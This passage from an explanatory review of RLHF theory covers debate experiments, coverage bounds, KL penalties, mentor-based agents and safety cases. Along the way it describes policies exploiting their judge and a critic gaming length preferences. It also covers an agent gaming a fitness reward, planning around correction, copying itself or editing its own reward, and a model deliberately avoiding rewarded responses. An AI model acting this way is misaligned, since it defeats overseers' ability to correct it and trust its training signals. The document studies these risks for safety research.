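| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic therefore reduced the kind of error that training exploits. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges also checked answers less often once a critic was present, and took its objections on trust instead of verifying them. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit beyond a single critique. Elasky and colleagues note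 that five pairings are too few to establish a law.

This experiment measures labels on answers from a model that isn't training against the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model against its judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores rose while the policy's accuracy fell, and the judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the same policy also acted as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

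Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Training with debate also used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch for solutions, which may explain some of the delay before the policy exploited the judge.

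The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs, critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favored length. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents the critic from giving a longer explanation when the judge needs one.

Human judges are closer to the case that matters for RLHF. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters in the debates and the consultant in the baseline.

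Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The evidence for debate over consultancy is weaker than those changes suggest. The percentages imply groups of roughly 92 and 80 people, so the difference in final accuracy, about 9 points, is little more than one standard error. The debate group also started with lower accuracy. An earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also favored debate, which raised accuracy by 6.9 points while consultancy lowered it by 1.3.

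When Carro and colleagues took a confidence-weighted vote among several people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion afterwards did not raise it further. As with the chess models, though, a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters share.

AI judges benefited less consistently. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop could be chance. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone held the correct view gave it up in 25.8% of cases, while a judge that alone held the wrong view switched to the correct one in 17.7%. This difference may come from how the researchers instilled the beliefs, and it reversed when the panels mixed different models. Experiments that use a small model in place of a human judge can therefore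 mislead in either direction.

People were right more often when they were more confident after a debate. Accuracy was 61.3% over all judgments and 75.0% over those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only 27.6% of judgments met that threshold. A developer who trained only on confident labels would have more accurate labels for far fewer comparisons. If people are least confident about the hardest questions, the filter would remove mostly those, and the remaining data would cover them worst.

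## Arguments over whether the coverage limit rules out aligning systems beyond human ability

The coverage results invite an argument that RLHF cannot handle systems more capable than people:

1. With a fixed set of comparisons, theorems give useful guarantees only against policies that the data covers.
2. Preference data contains no behavior beyond human ability.
3. Therefore, preference data cannot align a system whose behavior goes beyond human ability.

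The claim about guarantees is correct, but a missing guarantee doesn't mean training will fail. The claim about the data is false whenever the model writing the responses is better than people at the task. The conclusion also equates improvement with alignment. A related argument, that the problem lies with the judge rather than the data, is harder to answer.

### A ceiling set by the judge

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish two ways to reward an agent. In "human prejudgement", an expert rates an action, such as a proposed cake recipe, before anyone sees its consequences. A "grounded" reward measures the consequences, for example by asking someone who ate the cake whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton write that prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover strategies that the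 rater underrates. Later they omit the "usually" and write that agents trained this way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

The stronger wording is hard to reconcile with the simulated backflip, which judges recognized and rewarded but could not demonstrate. The weaker wording fits the experiments in which human approval rose while correctness stayed the same. This ceiling would remain even if judges labeled an unlimited number of new responses.

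Silver and Sutton's main recent example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that achieved a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system, without needing people to judge them.

Grounded rewards remove the judge's errors but not the coverage limit, which applies to measured rewards too. An archive of exam results gives a tutoring agent no information about a teaching method nobody has tried. AlphaProof got past its human examples because it produced new proofs as well as checking them. Foster and colleagues see the same promise of "super-human capabilities" in models that repeatedly propose answers and get reliable feedback. But their lower bound on model samples still applies, so the search takes too long unless the starting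 model contains what they call "hidden knowledge" of good responses.

Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. According to Fortune (2026), he has long argued that reinforcement learning is the only route to AI that surpasses human knowledge. The Decoder reports that some DeepMind researchers and many at Anthropic and OpenAI think language models can still improve a great deal.

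### What a missing guarantee leaves open

Lower bounds such as those of Zhan and colleagues describe the worst case, and the real reward function may be easier to learn. T-REX, for example, often beat its best demonstration without any guarantee that it would.

A developer can also test the finished policy. If judges compare 1,000 of its responses with the reference model's and prefer the finished policy's 600 times, its true win rate is between about 57% and 63%, with 95% confidence. This holds whatever the policy's coverage coefficient C is, because C limits how much can be learned about the policy from the old data, and the test collects new data from the policy itself.

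The drawback is that the developer has to run the policy to find out. This does little harm with a chatbot in a laboratory, but it may do great harm with an agent capable of irreversible damage, which is the kind of agent a developer would want assurance about in advance.

Tests also provide little evidence about rare failures. If 1,000 responses contain no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million responses without a failure, and the judge has to be able to recognize failures.

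### Responses from a model that is better than its judges

Preference data can contain superhuman behavior because a model usually writes the responses. That model may have learned from tasks with checkable answers, as AlphaProof did, and its responses can then include proofs that hardly any mathematician would find. The claim that the data contains no superhuman behavior would be true if people wrote the responses.

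The table compares two datasets of 10,000 comparisons about the same problem. The policy in question gives only responses that contain a correct proof. The last column is the simplified penalty √(C/n).

| Who wrote the responses | Share with a correct proof | C | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | one in a billion | 1,000,000,000 | 316 |
| A model trained with a proof checker | 30% | 3.3 | 0.02 |

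Although the policy is equally superhuman in both cases, the bound on a reward scale from 0 to 1 is useless for the human data and tight for the model's data.

The bound for the model's data is only as reliable as the labels. A proof checker can supply labels in mathematics, but nobody has such a checker for research strategies or long-range advice, and a judge may prefer the worse of two answers for reasons that more data won't correct. *Cognitive Science*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in human labels.

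The premise should therefore be that preference data can contain superhuman behavior, but not reliable judgments of behavior the judge can't assess. This premise leads to Silver and Sutton's ceiling, and better coverage doesn't solve the problem. Helping the judge might, though experiments with critics and debates have had mixed results.

### Improvement and alignment

A proof that fails to bound regret against a superhuman policy does not guarantee superhuman performance, but whether the system is safe is a separate question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean that a system will not autonomously take actions that could lead to egregious harm, even though it could. A policy that behaves exactly like a harmless reference model meets this definition, even though it performs no better than that model.

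Conversely, a system can become much more capable without becoming aligned. Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, makes this his main objection to Silver and Sutton in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that learning from experience will produce superhuman agents, but disagrees with them about how to make those agents do what people want.

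Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that combines measured signals according to the user's goal. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's feedback adjusts the reward function over time. Byrnes replies that an agent could score highly by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. The user's feedback would normally correct this, but a sufficiently capable agent could foresee the correction and plan around it.

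Byrnes's other objection resembles the coverage problem. An agent of this type chooses plans using a learned estimate of their value, and that estimate can be wrong about plans unlike any it has tried. Online learning corrects the estimate only after the agent carries out the plan, which is too late if the plan was for the agent to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function. Silver and Sutton think people can often correct a bad reward function step by step, but concede there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

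Byrnes also treats the apparent kindness of current language models as modest evidence that they really are kind, because they inherit most of their behavior from human text. If so, the penalty for moving away from the reference model has some value for safety. It stops a policy from reaching unfamiliar improvements, but it also keeps the policy near behavior that people recognize.

### Average rewards and single disasters

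Even a tight regret bound may not be enough for a safety claim, because it covers only average reward. Buhl and colleagues use a distinction due to Paul Christiano between low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage, and high-stakes ones. With a perfect training objective, online training can keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, within a constant times

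ρ × k × √T

where ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. Take ρ = 1, k = 100 and T = 100 million, and set the constant to 1. The total loss is then at most a million, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision can cost 10,000, the limit is 100 per decision, and the bound has no practical use.

Online training therefore does not depend on a fixed dataset, but it still allows a single catastrophic error. UK AISI makes this point in *Learning Theory*, another part of the same agenda, and asks whether systems could apply similar training to candidate actions before taking them.

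The original argument has further support because the guarantees assume a fixed distribution of prompts, while people will ask more capable systems to do new things. A dataset of everyday questions contains no prompt that asks a model to run a month-long research project, so even perfect coverage of responses to those questions gives no guarantee for such a project. *Learning Theory* makes the general point that training data fixes a model's behavior only on a narrow slice of inputs, and infinitely many functions agree on that slice but differ elsewhere.

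Real coverage coefficients can also be too large for the guarantee to be useful. If C is 7 × 10^10, the low end of the estimate for Anthropic's early models, the simplified penalty with 100,000 comparisons is about 850. A proof that a system's average reward is above −850 is no evidence of safety when rewards can't go below 0.

Bounds based on features can be much tighter, but they depend on the assumed form of the reward. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves such bounds for linear rewards and warns that the bounds may miss risks when human preferences are complex and non-linear. It adds that a stable learning algorithm will reproduce any societal biases in its training data.

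### Pessimism as a safety choice

A developer might choose to accept the coverage limit. Pessimism gives up gains that the data can't confirm, but it makes the learned policy at least as good as the reference on average. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent built around a similar trade-off. The agent learns continuously in an unknown environment where true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and trusted mentors, either people or AI policies, can take over from it.

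The agent initially believes that rewards could be as low as −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying anything new and believes it could lose a great deal. If it assigns probability p to receiving −L from now on, it values its situation at no more than 1 − (L + 1) × p. Whenever this value drops to −1 or below, a mentor chooses the next action. With L = 999, p = 0.2% is enough for the mentor to step in.

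The agent also hands control to mentors at random times to learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the number of steps on which it does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of steps so far, so the fraction of such steps goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentors in situations it knows well. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With the theorem's schedule and a discount factor of 0.99, the random handovers take up about 70% of the agent's time around the millionth step, 26% around the billionth and 4% around the trillionth.

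Their safety result concerns events that a short program, K bits long, can detect. If L is at least 2^(K + constant), the agent never causes the event until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and their upper bound on how often the agent falls back on a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L.

The rule doesn't distinguish good events from bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance its mentors can't match. An event that takes a long program to detect, whether a breakthrough or a disaster, can still happen without a mentor's example. The agent is a mathematical idealization that no computer can run exactly.

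The mentors have the same role as the reference model in RLHF, and the protection depends on how far people can trust them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how the protection can fail when the reference model only imitates a trusted person. Suppose the person never takes a certain harmful action, but the imitator takes it one time in 200. The imitation is nearly perfect by the usual measure, with a KL divergence of 0.005. A policy identical to the imitator still takes the harmful action and has a KL penalty of zero. A policy that always takes it has a penalty of only beta times log(200), or about 5.3 times beta.

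Cohen and colleagues prove that more demonstrations don't solve this. In a situation unlike anything in its data, a cautious imitator can't rule out simple behavior that the person would never choose, so it gives some probability to a policy that maximizes the reward by any means. Training can amplify that probability. The KL divergence needed is at most the combined length of a few short programs, such as one that computes the reward. If those programs totaled 100 bits, the divergence would be at most about 69 nats over the agent's whole lifetime. An agent that diverged by 25 nats per response would exceed that in three responses.

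A real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, exploited the same weakness when trained with a KL penalty, and the paper calls the result bad but not catastrophic. The theorem is about KL penalties. χPO's penalty for always taking the harmful action would be about 100 times beta, compared with 5.3 times beta under KL, but the policy could still take that action as often as the imitator does.

How much improvement developers give up by being pessimistic also depends on how they implement it. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares training with and without a KL penalty. Policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, but those trained with a pessimistic reward model did better without it. The paper concludes that the KL penalty had been excluding good policies. Developers may therefore be able to keep some of the improvement they give up for safety.

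### Guarantees as part of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, describe how theory about training could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is slightly superhuman and does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data center for about 12 hours at a time, doing what would take a person one to two weeks, and then the data center is reset. The company trains it through debate and continues training it during use. The developer would need to defend four claims:

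- Training has come close to the point where neither debater can do better by changing strategy.
- At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps the error rate from rising during use.
- The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate.

Instead of a dataset that covers superhuman behavior, the argument requires something similar, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. Ordinary sampling can miss a good response by chance, and a capable model might deliberately avoid one so that training doesn't reinforce it. The developer therefore needs evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to take many samples from a trusted model, say 1,000, and compare the best one with the trained model's responses. If it scores far higher, the trained model has missed a better response. This test can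 find only strategies that the trusted model sometimes produces, so it has a coverage limit of its own.

They also assume that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough, and they restrict the system to technical questions partly because they expect people to be less biased about those. They say that nobody yet knows how to get robust exploration guarantees, and that their sketch can't currently support a strong argument. In its research agenda, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the team expects such theoretical guarantees to be one piece of a safety case, alongside tests of a model's behavior and studies of its internals.

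*Learning Theory* raises a problem for any cautious system. If a model declines to answer when it is unsure, it avoids some harm, but its overseers never see its answers to the hardest questions and can't use them for training. A pessimistic policy that stays close to its data likewise limits what overseers can learn from the next round of comparisons. UK AISI lists as an open problem how to let a system decline while still guaranteeing that its overseers learn as much as possible.
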